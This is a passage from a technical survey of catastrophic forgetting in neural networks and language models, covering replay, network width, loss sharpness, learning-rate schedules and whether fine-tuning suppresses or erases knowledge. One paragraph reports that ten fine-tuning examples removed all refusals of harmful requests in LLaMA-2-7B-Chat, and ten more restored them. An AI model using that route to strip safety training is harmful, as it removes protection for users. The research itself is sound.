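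Replay adds no capacity to a model, yet with replay the same network could learn the mathematics and keep nearly all of its earlier skill. Most of the forgetting that replay prevented therefore cannot have come from a shortage of room. The effect was even clearer in a 2-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, to sort them and to add modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed each time it learned a new one. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks that it had generated itself, it forgot nothing.

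Most of these experiments used models of at most 46 million parameters. In the only one at the billion-parameter scale, Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The KL penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on general knowledge and science. But replaying another developer's pretraining data with ordinary next-token training made forgetting worse than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that unfamiliar text. They tested only one model at this scale, so the experiment does not show whether a floor remains there or how it changes with size.

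### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

Huang and colleagues' theory explains how a shortage of room can cause interference even between tasks that have nothing in common. In their simplest model, a network learns a mixture of tasks, each of which depends on features orthogonal to those of every other task. However, all the tasks share one internal layer of width N, which can represent only N features.

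Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the greatest utility. A feature's utility is its strength (how much of its task's answer depends on it) multiplied by the task's frequency. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and has five features, with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. A rare task makes up the other 5% and has one feature, of strength 1.

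| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Common task, feature 1 | 0.95 × 1 | 0.95 |
| Common task, feature 2 | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.2375 |
| Common task, feature 3 | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| Common task, feature 4 | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| Rare task, only feature | 0.05 × 1 | 0.05 |
| Common task, feature 5 | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network of width four keeps the first four common features and leaves out the fifth common feature and the rare one, so its loss is 0.038 + 0.05 = 0.088. If it replaced the fourth common feature with the rare one, its loss would rise to 0.059 + 0.038 = 0.097, and further training would reverse the change. A network of width five has room for one more feature. It keeps the rare one, because leaving that out would add 0.05 to the loss, while leaving out the fifth common feature adds only 0.038. The critical width for learning the rare task is therefore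 five.

The rare feature matters 16 times as much to its own task as the fourth common feature does to the common task, but the narrow network still leaves it out because it rarely comes up. More data in the same proportions would not help, but raising the rare task's share would. If that share were 15%, the rare feature's utility would be 0.15 and that of the common task's third feature would fall to 0.094, so a network of width three could include the rare feature.

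Width also weakens the gradients that the common tasks produce between one example of the rare task and the next. Huang and colleagues showed that these gradients have size at most 2√(u × r), where u is the greatest utility among the common features and r is the combined utility of the common features still missing. If all the places go to the common task, this limit falls from 1.29 at width one (2√(0.95 × 0.4405)) to 0.38 at width four (2√(0.95 × 0.038)).

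To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for as many as 1,280 training steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of examples was the same as in ordinary training. Narrow networks learned some of the rare task from each of these batches but forgot it before the next, while wide networks retained enough for their learning to accumulate.

They repeated the test in their language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, which use the OLMo design and were trained on up to 210 billion tokens. The artificial tasks mixed into the text were comparing tokens under an arbitrary ordering and a form of modular addition. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, half of which they kept for testing. Task examples appeared in training at rates from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

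The larger models learned rarer tasks and also answered examples that had not appeared in training. Concentrating the same number of examples into fewer, more widely spaced batches made the tasks harder to learn, as it did in the simple model. When 100 examples appeared every 100 batches, larger models retained more between appearances. That fits their lower gradient overlap, which Huang and colleagues measured only in selected neurons of the first layer.

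All of this concerns interference within pretraining, where a rare task eventually comes back. Applying it to fine-tuning is an inference, because the old data may never return. If it doesn't, the old features are of no use for the new training, and they would survive only if the network learned the new material before overwriting them. The theory may explain why replay works so well, since even a small share of old data makes the old features somewhat useful again.

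### Effects of early data on later learning

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, studied the related question of whether early training makes a network worse at learning something else later, and whether size prevents this. In their first experiments, small image classifiers spent 30,000 updates learning random labels for pictures of digits, clothing or Japanese characters. Over the next 120,000 updates they mostly learned the correct labels. Narrow networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with the correct labels, but in wide networks the difference almost disappeared.

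Harwani and Zheng also identified the most active units after each phase and divided the number of units on both lists by the number on either. This overlap generally fell as the networks grew. Random directions automatically overlap less in wider layers, but that effect does not explain the decline, because two random selections of 10% of the units would score about 0.05 at any width. The decline suggests that larger networks used different units for the two tasks even without broad pretraining. The pattern was less clear among the most active of these units, where the overlap rose again in larger networks.

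Using different units did not preserve the old material, though, and by the end networks of every size scored poorly on the random labels they had learned first. This may be partly because every fourth update in the second phase trained them on another set of random labels through the same output layer. The experiment is better evidence that larger networks have room for new learning than that they forget less.

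The tests on language are harder to interpret. Harwani and Zheng trained models of 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. In the first half of training, some models saw only English and others saw code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was 75% English for every model. At all three sizes, the models that started with something else had a higher final loss on English. However, the models that started with English saw more than twice as much English in total. Harwani and Zheng report that each half was long enough for training to largely converge, and they attribute the difference to limited capacity. But even though the training data increased with model size, the largest model processed only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, far less than the usual optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, so it is unlikely to have run out of capacity.

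### Why width could reduce interference

A model's room can mean the number of bits it can store or the number of directions that fit into a layer without overlapping much. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) notes that a layer with m dimensions can hold far more than m nearly orthogonal directions. For one especially even arrangement, the maximum is about m²/2. A layer with 1,000 dimensions could hold up to about 500,000 directions arranged this way, and doubling its width would quadruple that number.

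Width also enters the formula that Kaplan and colleagues derived for facts learned during fine-tuning. Learning M new facts disturbs an old one by an amount that scales with

learning rate × √(M × mean squared overlap / d)

where the overlap is between the subjects of the new facts and the subject of the old one, and d is the width. The model forgets the old fact if the disturbance exceeds the fact's margin over wrong answers. The width matters because the directions that stand for different answers also overlap less in a wider model.

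For 10,000 new facts with a mean squared overlap of 0.25, the square root is 1 at a width of 2,500 and 0.5 at a width of 10,000, so quadrupling the width halves the disturbance. If the subjects were also unrelated, their mean squared overlap would be about 1/d, and quadrupling the width would cut the disturbance to a quarter. These figures assume the learning rate and the margins stay the same, which may not be true of real models of different sizes. Kaplan and colleagues did not isolate the effect of width in their experiments.

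Goldfarb and Hand (2022), in *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks*, proved a related result for two regression tasks learned one after the other. The second task has the same answers as the first, but its inputs are randomly rotated. When the inputs carry enough signal, the rise in error on the first task is at most about 66√(n/p) times the error of an untrained model, where n is the number of examples and p the number of parameters. Quadrupling the parameters halves this limit. The limit is weak in practice because it falls below the error of an untrained model only when there are more than about 4,400 parameters per example. But forgetting also fell as models got larger in simulations with at most 20 parameters per example.

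The proof involves no pretraining. In a high-dimensional space, a random rotation leaves the two tasks almost orthogonal, so learning one barely affects the other. Real tasks are rarely related by a random rotation, and tasks that share features would benefit less from the extra dimensions.

### Size without pretraining

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021), Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether widening networks trained from scratch reduces forgetting. One network with two hidden layers learned to recognize handwritten digits at five successive angles. Widening its layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. Making a convolutional network eight times as wide reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points when it learned 20 small sets of image categories in turn.

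Limited capacity alone explains little of the forgetting. When Mirzadeh and colleagues trained their narrowest network on all five rotations of the digits at once, it reached 91.2% accuracy, so it had room for all of them. When it learned the rotations one after another, it ended at 65.9%. The widest network has about 220 times as many parameters, yet it still lost 26.7 points.

The effect of extra parameters also depended on where they were added. A convolutional network with 10 layers and 3.7 million parameters forgot 29.4 points, while one with 28 narrower layers and 3.6 million parameters forgot 36.2. Mirzadeh and colleagues also constructed two tasks on which a single linear layer forgets nothing but two linear layers in sequence can forget, even though both networks can represent the same functions. They concluded that forgetting "cannot be reduced to capacity alone". In their experiments,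 wider networks' gradients for different tasks were closer to orthogonal, fewer of their weights changed substantially, and their weights stayed closer to their earlier values.

These benefits may depend on short training. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained on each task for only five passes through the data. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) revisited the question and found that training to high accuracy increased average forgetting, since the networks had more accuracy to lose. The weights also still moved a long way relative to their starting values, even in networks wider than those used in practice. But theories that predict less forgetting in very wide networks assume that the weights hardly move.

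That could help reconcile the results with the 2020 experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues, in which width made almost no difference. They trained on each task for 30 passes, enough for the networks to classify every training image correctly. The later control with ResNets trained from scratch also used long training, and size made no clear difference there either. The studies also differ in their networks, tasks and measures, so training length is only a possible explanation.

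*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a larger effect of size without pretraining, in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Among versions trained from scratch, the smallest had a forgetting score of 0.11. With an 80-million-parameter vision component, enlarging the rest of the model from 17 million to 250 million parameters lowered the score from 0.06 to −0.05. A negative score means performance on earlier tasks improved as the model learned later ones.

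That contradicts the strongest version of the separation view, in which size helps only after pretraining. However, the comparison covers just five models, and the paper describes it as an initial investigation. An improvement on old tasks also suggests that the robot learned something from the later tasks that helped with the earlier ones, because spare room alone could prevent a loss but would not produce a gain.

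## The case that the fine-tuning step decides, whatever the storage

Separable storage and spare capacity are both properties of the pretrained network. A third view emphasizes how far fine-tuning moves the weights and how steeply the loss on old text rises in that direction. On this view, the same pretrained model can forget a lot or a little depending on the fine-tuning settings.

### A second-order estimate of forgetting

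Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. If the change is small, the loss L on old text becomes approximately

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g gives the slope of the old loss with respect to each weight. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the rate at which those slopes change as the weights move. After long pretraining the gradient is small, because training has already followed most of the downhill slope. That leaves

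forgetting ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × (length of Δ)² × (curvature along Δ)

A step of length 0.1 in a direction with curvature 100 raises the old loss by ½ × 0.01 × 100 = 0.5. The same step in a direction with curvature 1 raises it by 0.005. For a model with a loss of 3.2 nats, the first step would cut the typical probability of the right token from 4.1% to 2.5%, and the second would barely change it. A step of the same length halfway between the two directions raises the loss by about 0.25, nearly all of it from the high-curvature direction. Doubling the length of any of these steps quadruples the increase in loss.

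Sharpness is the loss's curvature in its most curved direction, so it limits how much forgetting a step of a given length can cause. A sharp model can still forget little if fine-tuning moves its weights along flat directions.

Storage still matters under this estimate. In the linear memory described earlier, suppose the loss is half the squared error and all inputs have length 1. The curvature of the old loss, along the direction in which training on a new input moves the weights, is then the square of the overlap between the new and old inputs. An overlap of 0.5 gives a curvature of 0.25, and an overlap of 0 gives none. But curvature also depends on the size of the old input. Doubling its length quadruples the curvature even if the angle between the inputs stays the same, so a network's loss can become sharper without its stored inputs becoming more alike in direction.

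The estimate fails if pretraining was too short to make the gradient small, or if fine-tuning moves the weights so far that higher-order terms matter. Watts, Li and colleagues tested it on 60-million-parameter models fine-tuned on code in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026). They computed the estimate from each run's actual weight change and compared it with the observed loss. The estimate was usually too high. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but got worse at higher rates and with longer pretraining. It therefore works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction, and it is least accurate for the runs that forget most.

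Adding more terms would not remove the problem. Su and Zhang proved that two systems can agree in value and in every derivative up to any chosen order near the starting point, yet behave differently once the weights leave that region. The optimizer also matters. With plain gradient descent, the effect of a small push to the weights stayed proportional to the size of the push over a whole run. With Adam, which scales the step separately for each weight, that proportionality broke down after about ten steps. Most of the experiments below use AdamW, a variant of Adam.

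### Models that get worse with more pretraining

Curvature became central to the debate when Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can leave a model worse off after fine-tuning. They used OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters whose developers had released checkpoints saved during pretraining. They fine-tuned these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant, and for each one chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following score.

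Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining, up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the 2.3-trillion-token one, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. Its overall performance matched that of a checkpoint pretrained on half as many tokens. The harm appeared beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were small.

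When they fine-tuned the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining harmed only old skills. Scores on the image task kept rising, while the losses on other tests grew. They found no harm in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter. The larger models may be protected by their size, or may not have reached the point where the harm begins.

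The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise to the weights. Noise of a fixed size raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity.

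Early in pretraining, the model improves faster than its sensitivity to weight changes grows, so longer pretraining still gives a better model after fine-tuning. Later, the growing sensitivity outweighs the improvement, and longer pretraining gives a worse model after fine-tuning. This reversal happens sooner when fine-tuning changes the weights more. A lower fine-tuning learning rate can delay it, but the model may then learn less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the rate that worked best for the new task, very long pretraining still led to worse predictions of web text after fine-tuning on four of six datasets.

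They also showed how such sensitivity can arise in a two-layer linear network. During pretraining the network learns a target matrix one component at a time, from strongest to weakest. If each layer is d × d and noise with standard deviation γ then disturbs every weight, learning a component of strength σ changes the loss of the noisy network by about

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, the first term is 0.5. Learning a component of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. The weak component still improves the undisturbed network, but learning it also adds to what noise can damage, and past a certain point that damage raises the loss by more than the component lowers it.

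In the fine-tuning version, the new task uses the same components at different strengths. Each component the network learned in pretraining adds roughly the squared difference between its old and new strengths to the forgetting. A component it has not learned stays at zero and adds nothing. The components are orthogonal and change independently, so storage in this network is perfectly separable, yet forgetting still grows with pretraining. However, some forgetting is unavoidable here because the new task requires different answers to the same inputs, which is not true of fine-tuning an English model on Spanish.

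### The effect of the fine-tuning learning rate

The clearest support for the third view comes from fine-tuning the same model in different ways. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates. They held each rate constant after a short warm-up and tracked the average score on six tests of general ability. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained at higher rates scored lower on those tests.

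Each comparison starts from a single set of pretrained weights, so neither the way knowledge is stored nor the amount of free room can explain the difference. In the linear memory, the learning rate changes only the number of steps. In a deep network, many settings of the weights fit the new data about equally well, and the learning rate influences which of them training reaches.

Rofin and colleagues matched the models on training loss rather than on loss for unseen conversations, so their result doesn't show that the models had become equally good at the new task. They also argue that equal loss means the models had moved equally far with respect to the fine-tuning objective. But the second-order estimate depends on distance in the weights, and at a high learning rate the weights can move further to reach the same loss. That extra distance may explain part of the extra forgetting.

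To see what had changed inside the models, they measured how far fine-tuning rotates a model's internal representations. They collected activations from the same layer before and after fine-tuning, centred each set on zero, and found the k orthogonal directions along which it varied most. Each set of directions spans a subspace. If the rows of Q_base and Q_FT contain the two sets, then

mean principal angle = (1/k) × Σ arccos(σᵢ)

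where σᵢ is the i-th singular value of Q_base Q_FTᵀ. These values are the cosines of the angles between the subspaces, once each direction has been paired with its closest counterpart. Two planes that meet at 30 degrees in three-dimensional space share one line, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees and the mean is 15. Identical subspaces have a mean of 0.

At the same fine-tuning loss, higher learning rates produced larger angles. Rofin and colleagues checked the measure on Gemma 3 with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into individual features. The distance the features had moved correlated almost perfectly with the angle. Neither measure shows that knowledge was lost, because a later layer might still be able to use a rotated representation after some adjustment.

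Most of the rotation happened early in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that, for individual updates in the first 100 steps, the angle of rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, while the reduction in loss showed diminishing returns. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.10 and rotates the representation by 1 degree, and a step twice as long lowers it by 0.15 and rotates it by 2 degrees. Lowering the loss by 0.30 then takes three small steps, with a total rotation of 3 degrees, or two large ones, with a total of 4. Raising the learning rate made the representations rotate further for each unit of loss reduction, and so did using later pretraining checkpoints at a fixed learning rate.

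### Does lowering the pretraining learning rate cause the harm?

Most developers lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because that reduces the final loss. Rofin and colleagues argue that lowering it also makes the model sharper and so causes the harm that Springer and colleagues found. Their argument starts from a limit on stable training. If the loss along one direction is ½hw², where h is the curvature and w the distance from the minimum, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. Lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 therefore raises the curvature limit from 200 to 2,000, so training can settle in sharper regions.

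In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches this limit and then hovers around it, so a lower learning rate allows it to rise further. The exact limit applies to plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Language models train on small batches with optimizers that rescale each step, so the theory suggests only that a lower learning rate tends to allow higher sharpness, without giving an exact limit.

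Rofin and colleagues looked for this tendency in the released checkpoints of five language models. Computing the Hessian's largest curvature is impractical at that scale, so they measured how much a model's predictions changed when they added a little random noise to its weights. This sensitivity increased during pretraining. In SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion, it stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in SmolLM3. Until then, the angle between the base and fine-tuned representations had stayed constant. One might expect that angle to shrink if pretraining were steadily separating the model's knowledge, or to grow if the model were running out of capacity.

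The timing doesn't prove that the learning rate was responsible, because developers often change the data in the same phase, as OLMo 2's did. Rofin and colleagues therefore continued training a late SmolLM3 checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sharpness followed a similar course in both runs and seemed to fall slightly. The researchers suspect that the runs were too short or that the substitute training data distorted the result, and they say they cannot claim causality.

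A larger experiment gives their account better support. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning-rate schedules, using the same number of tokens for each schedule in a comparison. In the 1-billion-parameter models, average curvature over all directions was two to three times higher with a falling rate than with a constant one. The models pretrained at a constant rate were worse at predicting text before fine-tuning but scored better after it.

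| Constant rate compared with the best falling schedule | Loss before fine-tuning | Average test score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.071 higher | 0.3 points higher |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.127 higher | 1.1 points higher |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 higher | 0.7 points higher |

These differences in score are small. They also measure the fine-tuned model's performance rather than how much it forgot, since a model can score higher because it learned more. Across the seven schedules for the smaller model, higher curvature went with lower scores after fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.71), but this comes from only seven runs.

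The learning rate can't be the whole explanation either. In the small models that Springer and colleagues pretrained, the rate fell to zero in every run, yet sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. The findings may be compatible, because a longer run with the same shape of schedule also spends more steps at low rates, which would give sharpness more time to build up. One could test this by lengthening only the constant phase, so that the number of low-rate steps stays fixed.

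### Pretraining in flatter regions

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains directly for flat regions. At each step it moves the weights a short distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This approximately minimizes the worst loss within distance ρ. At a minimum, the worst loss exceeds the loss at the minimum itself by about ½ × curvature × ρ². With ρ = 0.05, the value Watts and colleagues used, the excess is 0.125 for a curvature of 100 and 0.00125 for a curvature of 1. SAM would therefore favor the flatter minimum even if the loss there were 0.1 higher.

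Watts and colleagues pretrained models of 20, 60 and 150 million parameters with SAM or AdamW, on up to 192 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on five datasets at many learning rates and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting. The figure of 80% less forgetting comes from the best-known case, a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, its loss on old text rose by about 0.1 after SAM pretraining and 0.5 after AdamW pretraining. The gain was smallest on Tülu-3, an instruction dataset that is probably more similar to the pretraining text. All fine-tuning used AdamW, so any benefit from keeping the pretraining optimizer would have gone to the models pretrained with AdamW.

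SAM's advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. Watts and colleagues measured curvature along the direction that fine-tuning actually took. Curvature rose with longer pretraining under both methods, but it was always lower under SAM and rose more slowly. They conclude that SAM reduced forgetting through a flatter loss surface around the pretrained model, not through smaller fine-tuning steps. However, the direction depends on the pretrained model, so the measurement describes a model together with its fine-tuning run.

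Simpler changes to the pretraining learning rate also gave better frontiers. Higher peak rates helped, even at ten times the rate that minimized the pretraining loss. Lowering the rate over only the last 5% of pretraining gave a better frontier than lowering it over the last 20%, although 20% gave the best model before fine-tuning. Since the earlier Yano comparison varied only the schedule, the two studies together make a fairly strong case that the end of pretraining affects how well a model withstands fine-tuning.

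SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each step, so Watts and colleagues also tried it only while the learning rate was falling, which preserved much of the benefit. They then used it for a final 50 billion tokens of training on OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion. Compared with the standard recipe, this reduced the drop in general test scores by 31% after fine-tuning on one set of mathematics problems, 22% on another and 35% on Tülu-3. It didn't help after fine-tuning on text about music. These reductions are well below 80%, but SAM was used for only about 1% of this model's training.

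### Whether overtrained models are full or sharp

If a model of fixed size forgets more after longer pretraining, it could have no spare storage capacity, be at a sharp minimum of the loss, or both. One example is the 6-million-parameter model that Marek and colleagues pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter.

Neither rounding the weights nor adding random noise to them can separate sharpness from fullness. Watts and colleagues found that storing weights in 4 bits did much more harm after longer pretraining. This suggests sharpness, since rounding adds no new knowledge that would need room. But being full could be one cause of being sharp, because a model that packs more information into each weight may also need each weight to be more precise.

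Watts and colleagues compared models of the same size and pretraining loss but different sharpness. If forgetting depended only on how full a model is, these models should forget about equally, but the SAM models forgot less. On three of the five datasets, the AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43, while the SAM models kept improving. SAM models usually need at least as much text as AdamW models to reach a given loss, so their advantage is unlikely to come from having seen less text.

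Marek and colleagues found something similar without SAM. They pretrained 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates to the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish. Higher pretraining rates led to less forgetting, which fits the idea that high rates produce flatter regions. The difference remained when they penalized changes to the model's predictions on old text. Two models with equal loss may not store exactly the same amount of information, but both experiments make it hard to explain overtraining by capacity alone.

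Changing the path into fine-tuning also reduced the harm. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, fine-tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different stages of pretraining on Anthropic-HH and on Tulu-v1, an earlier set of instructions. Instead of switching abruptly to the new data, they minimized

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

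and raised α steadily from 0 to 1 at the start. For comparison, they also tried ordinary fine-tuning and replay of a fixed share of pretraining data throughout. Ordinary fine-tuning gave worse results from later checkpoints, as Springer and colleagues had found. With a gradual switch or replay, results held steady or improved, and the best result on Tulu-v1 came from the last checkpoint of all.

That checkpoint can't have lacked the capacity to learn to follow instructions, since it followed them better than any other checkpoint once the transition was gentler. But following instructions may require little new information, while learning Spanish requires a great deal, especially for a model with 6 million parameters that has seen only English. Capacity could therefore limit the Spanish experiments while sharpness accounts for most of the harm in OLMo-1B. The best evidence that the small models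 also lacked capacity is still that some of them never learned enough Spanish under the strong penalty on changes to old predictions.

In the language models Springer studied, longer pretraining at a fixed model size increased forgetting, and the curvature along the fine-tuning direction also rose. This counts against a simple version of separable storage, which predicts that longer pretraining reduces forgetting, as it did in Ramasesh and colleagues' vision transformer. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) similarly reports that longer pretraining made small image models less sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning but could make language models more sensitive, including OLMo checkpoints fine-tuned on mathematics problems.

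The separation view could still be correct in a more careful form, in which pretraining reduces the overlap between items but makes the loss rise more steeply whenever any one of them changes. Forgetting would then grow despite better separation. Curvature measurements alone can't rule this out, because curvature combines overlap with the strength of the network's responses. Testing it would require measuring overlap and response strength separately at successive checkpoints of one language model.

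## The case that much forgotten knowledge is still there

A fourth view is that much of the seemingly forgotten knowledge survives, and that fine-tuning mostly changes how the model uses it. In the first three views, fine-tuning destroys the knowledge.

The last step in a language model turns a hidden state into a score for every possible next token, and a modest change in those scores can remove a behaviour almost completely. Suppose a bilingual model is equally likely to start a sentence in French or English. If fine-tuning lowers the score of every French word by 10, the chance of French falls from one half to about 1 in 22,000 (each unit of score changes the odds by a factor of e). The model then almost never writes French, even if the layers that interpret French are unchanged. This is suppression, in which a behaviour is lost but the internal representations that support it remain.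 Knowledge is erased when those representations are lost too.

An ordinary test score looks the same in both cases, so researchers use other methods to tell them apart.

| Method | What a positive result shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: train a simple classifier to read an item from the model's activations | The activations still carry the information | The model may no longer use it |
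| Changed prompt | The weights can still produce the behaviour | A failure may only mean that nobody found the right prompt |
| Brief retraining | The ability returns faster than a new model could learn it | The model may be relearning, unless the test covers items left out of the retraining |
| Weight repair: undo part of the change that fine-tuning made | The damage can be undone without losing the new skill | The original weights may supply the missing knowledge |

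### Early evidence of suppression

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and Lubana concluded that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them, and a few gradient steps on a related task can bring a hidden capability back. At about the same time, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task a prompt calls for. They recovered lost capabilities by changing the prompt, without updating the weights.

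Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?*, used retraining to look for the point at which fine-tuning starts to erase knowledge. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on instructions for ten passes through the data. They then briefly trained the fine-tuned models on web text like that used in pretraining, choosing passages that a LLaMA model already predicted well so that the retraining would teach little new. Retraining models from the early passes brought their scores on two knowledge tests back to the original level or above it. Retrained models from the later passes predicted web text about as well as the original model but still scored lower on the tests. Zhang and colleagues call the recovered loss pseudo forgetting and the remaining loss actual forgetting. The evidence for actual forgetting is weaker, because longer or different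 retraining might have recovered more.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They then retrained the model at that point on questions about half of the old people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, even though the retraining data contained no answers about the people in the test. When they instead retrained the model from the end of fine-tuning, accuracy returned to 96%.

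The model cannot have relearned those answers, so almost all of the facts must have survived. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. But they had trained the model on the old facts until it knew them almost perfectly, and they fine-tuned it at a very low learning rate, so the facts may have been more likely to survive than usual. The loss was also hard to prevent. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on questions about the original people only from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%.

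A similar pattern appeared in the safety training of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Fine-tuning on ten examples that taught the model to obey every request cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 0%. Fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because refusing is a uniform behaviour that a model might relearn from a few examples.

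### Deleting rules from an artificial language

With real text, it is hard to say exactly which internal representation should survive fine-tuning. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a language whose structure they knew completely.

Each sentence in the main experiment starts as a single symbol, which expands into a pair of symbols. Each of those expands into another pair, and so on through four levels, producing 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols at each level, and each has six alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two different symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can reconstruct the whole tree of expansions from the tokens. A sentence takes 15 expansions, so the grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sentences, or about 11 trillion.

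Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language. They then deleted three of the six expansion rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sentences that used only the other three. The model only had to learn which rules were still in use. There are 20 ways to keep three rules out of six, so this takes about 4.3 bits for each of the 96 symbols, or 415 bits in all. A model of this size can store millions of bits, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain what it forgot.

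During fine-tuning, the model was tested on how well it predicted the last token of three families of sentences, all valid in the original language.

| Test family | Rules in the sentence | Loss during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept grammar | Kept rules only | Falls smoothly towards the best possible value |
| Deleted grammar | Deleted rules only | Rises early and goes on rising |
| Deleted grammar in context | Kept rules for the four expansions that lead to the last token, deleted rules for the other 11 | Falls at first, stays near the best possible value, and rises only much later |

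The third family tests whether the model can still read rules that it no longer writes, and for a long time it could. The share of deleted rules in the sentences it generated soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But when Luo and colleagues replaced a kept expansion in the input with a deleted synonym, the model's hidden state barely changed, which means it still treated the two as equivalent. The similarity between the hidden states began to fall only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps, about when the loss on the third family began to rise.

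That agreement matters because a probe alone might detect information that a model no longer uses. Here the model's own predictions depended on the information, and they got worse when the representations did.

The model stopped using deleted rules at the lowest level first. With three rules kept per symbol, suppression at each higher level took about √3, or 1.7, times as long as at the level below. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the training signal, which is initially proportional to the difference between the old and new probabilities of the next token. A higher-level rule can lead to many different tokens, so deleting it changes each probability less. They note that their derivation is strictly justified only for the lowest level.

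### Why suppression is fast and erasure slow

The two processes also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The optimizer in these experiments, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step, however large or small the gradient. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight moves a distance of about η × t in t steps. If they point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance is only about η × √t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

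steady push: D/η

random drift: (D/η)²

For a distance of 0.01, a tenfold cut in the learning rate has these effects:

| Learning rate | Steps under a steady push | Steps under random drift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

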